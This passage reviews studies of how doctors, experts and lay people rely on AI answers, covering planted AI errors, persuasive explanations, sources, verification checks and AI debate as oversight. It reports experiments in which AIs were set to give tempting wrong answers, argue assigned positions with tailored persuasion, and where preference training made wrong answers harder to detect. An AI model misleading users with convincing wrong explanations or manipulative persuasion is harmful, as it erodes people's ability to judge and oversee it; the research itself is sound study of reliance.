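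If doctors resist AI errors because they already have a diagnosis in mind, they should resist less when they see the AI's answer first. This can be partly tested because some participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. Among doctors who read written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Among lay people, it was 8.4 points higher on average, which was not statistically significant.

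Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes this as the weak point in doctors' protection. But people in both groups ended up about equally accurate whichever answer came first.

People who deferred to the AI also did worse without it. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for other lay people. Among doctors, the gap was about 19 percentage points. Xu thinks the people who could gain most from AI are often the ones it misleads most easily.

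### Did the doctors have anything to lose?

Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate. Lay people's accuracy fell 21.1 points, from about 70%, when they read explanations of wrong answers, so they lost roughly three in ten of their correct answers. If doctors had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points. With about 38 doctors per explanation type and two or three wrong AI answers per doctor, that is about three fewer correct answers per group, which the experiment could easily have missed.

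The scoring could also hide over-reliance. A doctor who replaces her wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI has relied on it too much, but her score doesn't change. This can't happen when there are only two possible answers, as there were for the lay people.

The diagnosis a doctor had in mind was usually wrong, which also complicates Xu's explanation. A wrong diagnosis can stop a doctor from adopting the AI's correct answer as well as its error. Even counting their second and third choices, doctors with the AI's help named the right disease in only about 60% of cases, compared with 79% for the AI itself.

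Lay people and doctors did different tasks, so a more useful comparison is between the doctors and 320 medical students who did the same task. The students followed the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. After adjusting for age and other differences, Xu and colleagues found that doctors were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 points. People who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those who knew less.

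The "deferential" label partly measures skill, though. Suppose a doctor is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI. The chance that she gets two particular cases wrong is 0.885 × 0.885, or about 78%. If those are the two cases the AI gets wrong, she counts as deferential, although the AI had no influence on her. For a doctor who is right 30% of the time, the chance is 49%. Skilled people would therefore be labeled deferential less often even if nobody listened to the AI. This also weakens the finding that deferential people did worse on their own.

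Compared with people who had one to three years of clinical experience, those with 10 to 20 years deferred to the AI less often, but those with more than 20 years were not clearly different. This pattern is less regular than Columbia DBMI's statement that resistance to errors rose directly with clinical experience.

The doctors and students also answered three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a loaf in 40 days, and people had to say when it covered half the loaf (day 39). People were 4.4 points less likely to be deferential for each puzzle they solved, so solving all three made about twice as much difference as being a doctor rather than a student. This somewhat supports the view that general critical skills matter, though the same caution about the label applies.

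### Experience and resistance

Radiologists provide a clearer comparison because their accuracy started high enough for a drop to be visible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

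| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of these mammograms wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists were right only five percentage points more often than inexperienced ones. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made everyone too trusting, although people would also come to trust a good real system because it is usually right.

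*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI advice. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

Experience may help people catch AI errors partly through something other than knowledge. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 47 trained tutors and 48 other people a short lesson, then asked them to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Without AI, the tutors were right 70% of the time and the others 71%, so the tutors' training gave them no measurable advantage on this task.

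On the items that the AI got wrong, tutors working alone were wrong 52% of the time and untrained participants 54%. When people saw the AI's wrong answer, these error rates rose to 66% for tutors and 76% for untrained participants. The tutors resisted the AI's errors better even though they were no better at the task. But they also rejected more of its correct answers, which *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes as typical of experts, and they were less accurate overall than the untrained group. Their resistance to the AI's errors may therefore come partly from a general readiness to disagree.

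An experiment on investing shows that people can resist an AI's advice without having spotted a mistake in it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three company shares, discussed them with an AI that had been assigned a ranking to argue for, and then ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to a person's circumstances and values, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. People did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy when it tailored its arguments.

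In an exploratory analysis, people who said they knew less about investing seemed easier to influence. But several rankings of the shares were reasonable, so people who were harder to influence were not necessarily judging the shares better.

People who reject many wrong AI answers may be catching errors or may just disagree with the AI often, so researchers also need to count how often they reject right answers. *EduPanel* (2026) measured both rates among experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct ratings. That is far better than disagreeing at random, but they still missed more than half of the errors.

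Missing an error did not always lead to a worse decision. The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong, and 17% when it was right. This fits Xu's idea that having one's own answer first gives some protection, but it also means the experts made little use of the AI when it was right.

### When experts are misled

AI helped less experienced doctors most in a test on diagnosing rare blood diseases. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recruited 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels of experience. The doctors read hospital records, gave a diagnosis, saw ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model and answered again. The two groups without specialist experience improved enough that they no longer did significantly worse than the blood specialists, whose performance hardly changed.

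When the list left out the right disease, doctors' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that poor output misleads doctors, but a doctor who sensibly ignored the list would also have kept the same answer. With seven doctors in each group, the study was too small to show whether specialists were better at resisting bad lists. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* included 42 orthopaedic doctors, also too few to establish whether seniority affected how much they gained.

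AI errors can mislead even specialists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 difficult cases to 101 American radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. When GPT-4 offered a single wrong diagnosis, with or without its reasoning, the radiologists adopted it 25% to 31% of the time. When the wrong diagnosis was at the top of a list of five, they adopted it 63% to 80% of the time. The format made a large difference even among people with similar training, possibly because doctors often think in such lists themselves.

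### Which errors knowledge catches

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers using AI assistants for their own research. Two went to check an answer because it seemed to credit a claim to the wrong source. But familiarity with a subject could also make people less careful. One researcher accepted a suggested concept without checking it because she already knew the concept and a scholar associated with it.

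Researchers tended to check parts of a summary when they knew the paper, but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. Six noticed mistakes and let them pass. One saw that the assistant had written "GPT-4" where the paper said "GPT-4v" and decided, probably rightly, that it didn't matter.

Experts may also not look for errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts set out to check whether an AI system's citations were correct. The others came across wrong citations by chance.

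Knowledge seems to help most when an answer contradicts something a person knows and has in mind. It helps less when the wrong answer is close to the right one or contains familiar names, as in the Moses illusion. Omissions are also harder to catch. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of the cases where the AI reported something that wasn't there (false positives), but only 40% of the cases where it missed something (false negatives).

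A pharmacist would probably reject an answer that blamed a patient's cough on a tablet that doesn't cause coughs, but she would be less likely to notice that the answer had overlooked another tablet the patient takes.

Subject knowledge also helps more when people and the AI tend to make mistakes on different cases. Xu and colleagues found that the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when the symptoms were unusual or the photograph contained something unexpected. Human knowledge is most useful in those unusual cases, because people can see what the AI misses. In the tutoring experiment, people working alone made mistakes on more than half of the items that the AI got wrong, so they were in a poor position to correct it.

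A little knowledge did not protect people much from AI errors in these experiments, which weakens the case that modest knowledge is enough. A short lesson did not keep lay people from accepting wrong diagnoses of moles, and moderately experienced radiologists did only slightly better than beginners. But judging a mole or a mammogram is hard even for doctors. Many everyday errors are easier to spot, and a parent could question a dose ten times too high without years of training.

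None of these studies assigned knowledge at random. Doctors know more than lay people, but they are also used to making diagnoses and taking responsibility for them. A better experiment would teach a randomly chosen half of several hundred novices about a subject for a few weeks, and teach the other half something unrelated. Everyone would then answer questions before and after seeing an AI's answers, which would contain a few errors, including obvious mistakes, subtle ones and omissions. The questions would have to be easy enough that people often got them right on their own, so that a bad AI answer could make their answers worse.

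Researchers would record when people switched to the same wrong answer the AI gave and how often they rejected its right answers. If the people who had studied the subject rejected more wrong answers but no more right ones, their knowledge would be helping them catch errors. If they rejected more of both, the lessons might only have made them more willing to disagree with the AI.

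## Do people recognise when they cannot judge an answer?

People who can't tell whether an answer is right can still protect themselves if they notice that they can't tell. They can leave the question open, look elsewhere or ask someone who knows. The view that general critical skills are enough depends on people noticing, because someone who never doubts an answer has no reason to check it, by lateral reading or otherwise.

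### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI can give them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely describe in writing, and an AI model that got them wrong almost every time.

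In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to every question, and the unpaid participants declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without it.

People with the AI answered more questions and got fewer right. Across the unpaid groups whose accuracy the researchers scored, they were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. So the AI must have led people to drop answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped. In one experiment, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

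Three of the experiments also paid some people for accuracy. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. These are the results from the experiment that first reminded people of the rule before every question:

| Group | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
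| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people consult the AI less, about 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. They also declined slightly more often and got more answers right. On these figures, though, they still lost about 36 cents each, compared with 3 cents for paid people who had no AI. They would have lost nothing if they had declined every question. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI makes people less willing to use their own judgment, not less able to. But the sums were small, and people might be more careful with more at stake.

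### Cognitive surrender

People can't work out the colour of a cartoon turtle by reasoning, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found much the same behaviour with problems that people could solve by thinking. They call it "cognitive surrender": people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

In their three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, like the one about the mouldy loaf. Most could consult GPT-4o on the same page. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time.

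In the first experiment, people without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% figure probably exaggerates how much people surrendered to the AI. The AI's wrong answer was the one people find most tempting, and people without the AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" it would have given that answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People lost about three in ten of their right answers, even though many never opened the chat.

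Confidence was 77% with the AI and 65% without it, and confidence did not clearly fall among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. This may partly depend on who asks for help. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that confidence tracked accuracy less closely among people who chose to request advice, but simply showing people advice did not have this effect.

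People were better at resisting the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI less, scored higher on a short intelligence test, or enjoyed thinking hard. Trust was the most consistent predictor of the three. In the second experiment, which put some people under time pressure, only trust predicted whether people followed the AI.

We can explain the result for intelligence without assuming that people know when to doubt an answer. People who are good at puzzles can solve them and then see that the AI's answer is wrong. We therefore learn little about what they would do with a question they couldn't solve, such as whether a tablet causes coughs.

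In the third experiment, some people earned money for each right answer and were told straight away whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others, and were right more often on those puzzles (45.5% compared with 30.7%). But their advantage was at least as large on the one puzzle they did without the AI, which 64.2% of them got right, compared with 42.4% of the others. Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, no less than the drop of about 12 points for people without money or feedback. Much of the gain seems to have come from trying harder at the puzzles.

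### Assistants that are usually right

Following a reliable assistant is usually sensible, so researchers need wrong answers to see whether people notice them. Both teams planted errors because a good assistant makes too few mistakes for a small experiment.

But people bring expectations from the assistants they already use. Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but they often got the others right. Someone used to those models therefore had some reason to accept an answer about a turtle.

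People can also be right to decline less often. If an AI were right about 80% of such details, people with no idea of the answer should accept the AI's, and a confidence of 76 would be slightly too low. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether declining falls by as much when the AI is usually right.

Based on Shaw and Nave's figures, if people responded in the same way to an assistant that was right on 95% of the puzzles, they would solve roughly 69% of them (0.95 × 71.0 + 0.05 × 31.5), compared with 45.8% alone. So people can gain a lot from a good assistant even if they hardly question it. They would do worse only on the 5% it got wrong.

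More doubt would help with that 5% only if people could aim it. In the first experiment, they rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3% of the right ones. Since about half of the answers were wrong, about 73% of the rejected answers deserved it. With an assistant that was wrong 5% of the time, the same habits would give

0.05 × 20.2 ÷ (0.05 × 20.2 + 0.95 × 7.3) ≈ 13%

People would throw out about seven right answers for every wrong one.

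In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. People rejected its advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. They rejected 35% to 44% of the wrong advice, depending on the interface. Richer interfaces made people follow correct advice more often but did not help them tell it from wrong advice.

People might learn from experience when to doubt an assistant, if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss hard questions in physics, probability and logic with an assistant that argued for an answer. The assistant was always right for some people and always wrong for others.

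When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the good assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, the good assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%. People relied heavily on the assistant from the start and relied on it less only once they had evidence of mistakes. They had only five conversations, but an assistant that is never right should be the easiest kind to catch. Outside the laboratory, people often never see the correct answer.

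### How far advice moves people

People don't always accept too much of an AI's advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each and asked how likely it was that the person was over 21. An AI then gave its prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and people could revise their estimate. The AI was an existing age-estimation model with no planted errors, and it classified 76.3% of the photographs correctly.

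People's estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before they saw the AI's advice and 66.2% after. They would have done better to copy the AI. They left their estimates unchanged 78.6% of the time.

Bayes' rule gives a standard to compare them with. The AI's advice was "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so this advice should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 2.75. The advice was "under 21" for 17.5% of the over-21s and 70% of the others, so this advice should multiply the same odds by 0.25. The table shows the results of applying the rule to people's average estimates when the AI disagreed with them. The middle rows are approximate.

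| Estimate before the advice | AI's advice | Estimate by Bayes' rule | People's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 6.6% | 31.8% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 69% | About 53% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 23% | About 47% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91.0% | 77.6% |

People who were almost certain changed their estimates much more than the rule allows, while people who were unsure changed theirs much less than they should have. Those who already leaned towards the AI's answer hardly changed their estimates, although agreement is evidence too. Someone who is 70% confident in "over 21" should rise to about 87% when the AI gives the same answer.

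These comparisons assume that the AI's mistakes have nothing to do with what a person sees in the photograph. Kovach and colleagues treat this assumption with caution because it may well be false. A 17-year-old who looks 30 could fool both the person and the AI, so the AI's agreement would be weaker evidence that the person's judgment is right.

The large movements may also be more sensible than they look. People were right less than two-thirds of the time, yet they chose figures from 96% to 100% more often than any other range of that width. Anyone who realised that their 97.6% was a hunch should have moved further than the rule requires. We can't tell from the experiment whether people reasoned this way, but it would have been a sensible way to allow for the limits of their own judgement.

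About half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was, both overall and for each age group, but this made hardly any difference to how they used its advice. They still ended up less accurate than the AI, which counts against the view that users need only good evidence of reliability.

The experiments differ in too many ways to say why people relied heavily on the AI for films but only lightly for faces. It may be because most of us think we can judge a face, but few of us remember a film detail such as what was on the bow of a pirate ship. It may also matter that the people judging faces had to commit to an estimate first, and that the AI gave them a verdict without an argument.

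### Does AI literacy help?

Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* suggests that people who know more about AI overestimate themselves more when they use it. Knowing where AI systems tend to fail may therefore make people less likely to doubt an answer that has no obvious flaws.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 246 people used ChatGPT to help them solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. On average, they got 13 right, about 3.5 more than an earlier group without AI, but thought they had got 16.5 right. They then rated their own AI literacy on three scales.

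People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, so self-rated technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people. The scales for judging AI critically and for using it in practice were not significantly linked to overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues call these correlations small and advise caution.

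Co-author Robin Welsch made a stronger claim in the news report, saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". A correlation can't show that literacy causes overconfidence. It may arise because people who rate themselves highly on one questionnaire also do so on the next.

Self-ratings are a weak measure of AI literacy. After the workshop described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students managed their use of a language model better in a science task. But their ratings of their own AI knowledge predicted neither how they behaved nor how well they did.

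In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) looked at subject knowledge and AI literacy together. They asked 85 people to use GPT-4o and data on a home's appliances to find five changes of habit that would cut the household's energy bill. They sorted the participants into four groups by self-reported knowledge of home energy and of AI, and compared the groups on 20 measures.

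Only the rate at which people identified appliances differed significantly, and AI literacy accounted for the difference. Jung and colleagues suggest that language models may even out differences in expertise. But with 20 tests at the usual threshold, chance alone would produce one positive result on average. The groups had only about 21 people each, so the study could also have missed real differences. It also did not test whether people could catch a wrong answer, which is where either kind of knowledge should matter most.

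However, in *The Decision to Verify*, people who knew more about chatbots tended to do better when the chatbot was wrong. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people wrong answers with explanations designed to persuade, and people trusted these explanations nearly as much as honest ones. Those who already trusted AI highly were among the easiest to mislead, as were younger people and people with less formal education. Teaching people to trust AI less might therefore protect some of them, though that study compared different people and did not test teaching.

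Lowering trust seems fairly easy. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy higher afterwards than a control group did. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because both lessons discussed what AI gets wrong. A general loss of trust could easily make people less accurate when the assistant is usually right.

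### Testing doubt where errors are rare

Evidence is missing on assistants whose mistakes are uncommon and unplanned. Researchers could choose questions that a current model gets right about 95% of the time and show people its actual answers, including the errors. If 1,000 people answered 40 questions each, they would encounter about 2,000 errors in total, which is plenty to study.

Before seeing each answer, people would say whether they expected to be able to judge it. They could then accept it, give their own answer or pay a small fee to pass the question to an expert. One group would start with a lesson on where this model tends to fail, another with a general warning that AI makes mistakes, and a third with a lesson on something else. Half of each group would see the correct answers as they went along.

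If the lesson on the model's failures led people to decline to judge more of its wrong answers but few more of its right ones, AI literacy would give them the kind of doubt that general critical skills depend on. If the general warning worked just as well, the details of how models fail would hardly be worth teaching.

People's predictions about which answers they could judge would be just as informative. If they accepted errors as often on questions they felt able to judge as on questions they did not, that feeling would not help them decide what to check. They would have to go by something else, such as the stakes.

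## Can explanations and sources replace missing knowledge?

If people rarely notice when they can't judge an answer, an assistant could show them the information they lack before they ask. For example, someone who has never heard of Alicia Vikander could learn from the page that she is Swedish. Goyal and colleagues, who used that example, ran an early experiment on how much such information helps.

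### Supplying the missing fact

Ninety-five people in the United States each judged ten answers from a small question-answering model, of which seven were right and three were wrong. Each question took two facts to answer, such as who starred in a film and which country she comes from. Everyone saw a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the right answer, and some also saw a second paragraph with the background fact they needed to check it.

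People agreed with 47% of the wrong answers when they had the background, compared with 61% when they didn't. Their agreement with right answers was about the same (88% with the background and 89% without). Their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference that may be due to chance, and they would have scored 70% by agreeing with every answer.

The background also made people more confident in their mistaken judgments. Average confidence in these judgments was 3.89 on a five-point scale among people who saw the background, which contained the decisive fact, compared with 3.55 among people who didn't.

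Even when the researchers highlighted the relevant sentences, people agreed with 46% of the wrong answers, so trouble finding those sentences doesn't explain these errors. The harder part was probably connecting what they read to the question. A reader has to remember that the question asked for a non-Swedish actress, read that Vikander is Swedish, and see that this rules her out.

Another group saw useful background with some answers and related but not useful background with others. They agreed with 93% of the right answers when the background was useful and 74% when it wasn't. So people read the background, and many noticed when it didn't support an answer. They were worse at noticing when it contradicted an answer. Goyal and colleagues suspect that an irrelevant paragraph is easier to spot than a mistake in reasoning.

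Participants probably also accepted some errors because they trusted the AI. One participant noticed that an article covered only one of the two games in a question, but chose "certain" anyway because the AI was usually right. Some questions may have been faulty too.

The researchers chose the background knowing the right answers, which a real assistant can't do. An assistant that has wrongly chosen Vikander wouldn't necessarily mention her nationality.

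Even so, the background led people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, as a good aid should. An aid that only makes answers more persuasive will raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

### Explanations

Assistants usually offer an explanation instead of one well-chosen fact. In the skin-diagnosis experiments, written explanations made lay people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation, using problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Their 125 participants were high-school graduates, who could follow some of the science but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

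| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments, for and against an answer, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations mainly persuaded. But their figures suggest that the model's full reasoning also helped. People who read it accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. Acceptance was 21 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, both with the full reasoning and with the two-sided arguments. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points.

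With 25 people in each group, each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. If the pattern holds, two-sided arguments are better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Those who might have found it were right 47.4% of the time with the answer alone and 64.0% with arguments for and against it. Those who couldn't solve the problem were right 46.7% of the time with the answer alone, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with the full reasoning. But people who said they knew the solution were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and only 61.5% with arguments for and against. Perhaps some of them doubted what they knew after reading the arguments,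 though few responses fell into this group.

This fits Goldman's view that novices find arguments hard to use. An argument against an answer to a physics question is more useful to someone who half remembers the law the argument uses than to someone who doesn't know it.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, although a different model had written those arguments after the AI had answered. They rated the AI's actual reasoning as helpful only 56.5% of the time. When they did, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly.

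Specialists seem better able to use explanations. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI. A single diagnosis added 5.0 points and a list of five diagnoses added 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance. The researchers credit the reasoning with helping doctors spot the AI's errors.

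That explains the difference from the list, which misled many radiologists. It doesn't explain the difference from the single diagnosis, because radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). In cases where its correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. A separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured the reasoning, so it may help, but probably by less than 12 points.

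Explanations from more accurate models can be harder to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well raters could judge from an explanation whether an answer was right, in mathematics and general knowledge. Their score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to score lowest, mostly because raters misjudged their wrong answers.

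Training may be part of the cause. Developers often train models on which of two answers people prefer, and in one model this training made wrong answers harder to catch. Other AI models stood in for people as raters. Among errors these raters had missed when they saw the answer alone, the share they caught with the explanation fell from 72% to 60% after the training. Explanations didn't help the 19 students in a small check, who judged 83.6% of answers correctly without them and 80.9% with them.

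Zhu and colleagues found that rewording the explanations or stating the model's confidence didn't make errors easier to catch. Errors became easier to catch only when the researchers added information from outside the explanation. For mathematics, they added a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, and for facts, they added an external fact-check. People also benefited from new information in the experiment on background facts.

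### Sources and passages

A link also offers new information if the reader opens it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight hard questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and most people in a pilot study had picked the wrong one. Wrong answers therefore looked more plausible than right ones, as the top row of the table shows.

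| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with wrong answers almost to the level seen with neither.

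The links had this effect even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links and ignored them. The difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. More worryingly, people who opened a source still got most of these questions wrong, even though the sources were generally accurate and relevant.

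*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) uses this experiment to distinguish cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that make it look more authoritative. A link can do either. Several of Theta's users said that links made an answer more credible just by being there, so an irrelevant link would have persuaded them as much as a good one.

Contradictions within an explanation helped some people reject wrong answers without any outside source. Asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers can work out from those figures that the share is about half, even if they know no geography. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. But only three of the twelve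 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so readers can't count on finding one.

An assistant can also show readers the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group checked them against the whole article, another against the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third against an AI's explanation.

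Given the article, people accepted 71.5% of the details, compared with 64.7% given the paragraphs and 86.5% given the explanation. Combined with their overall accuracy, these rates imply that they accepted roughly 26% of the wrong details with the article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. People took 33 seconds per correct judgment with the paragraphs and 46 with the article, but they rejected a few more of the right details with the paragraphs.

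Irons and colleagues had instructed the AI to justify each detail, so its explanations were not a fair check, although participants understood that a different AI was checking whether each detail was correct. An AI that looked for errors would probably do better. But users get much the same kind of justification when they ask an assistant to explain its own answer, which is a practical example of the circularity problem.

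Users need little knowledge to check a short answer against a passage from its source. If the article places a study in Scotland and the AI says Alberta, any reader will notice. Lists and summaries are harder to check, because a three-paragraph excerpt may leave out the sentence that shows what is wrong. People judged these most accurately when they had the whole article, although the difference between the article and the excerpt could be due to chance. In either case, the reader learns only whether the answer matches the article. Readers may need subject knowledge or some lateral reading to tell whether the article is right.

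### Small checks that can fail

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out mathematically when a check should count as evidence. An explanation doesn't count by itself, because an AI can write one for a false claim. A check counts if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the AI writes.

In one example, an assistant tells a conference organiser that a schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule breaks five of 20 requirements about speakers and rooms. If the organiser picks ten requirements at random and checks them against her records, she will miss all five problems less than 2% of the time. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, she will miss it half the time. She should pick the requirements herself, because the assistant might offer ones that the schedule meets.

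More checks aren't always better, because people make mistakes. If the organiser misreads one entry in 50 and rejects the schedule whenever a check seems to fail, she will reject a good schedule about 18% of the time with ten checks (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Zhang and colleagues show how to choose a number of checks that keeps both kinds of error acceptably low, when such a number exists. They tested related ideas only with AI models in both roles, with mixed results, so it isn't known how well people would do.

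The organiser can make each check without special expertise, but she needs a complete list of requirements. If nobody wrote down that a speaker uses a wheelchair, she can check every item and still put him in a room up a flight of stairs. Nobody has written such a list for the woman with the cough.

### Two AIs and a judge

A second AI might find a weak point that the user can't. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute.

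In the first results, from 2022, short debates failed to improve judges' accuracy, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debate did better in 2023, when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

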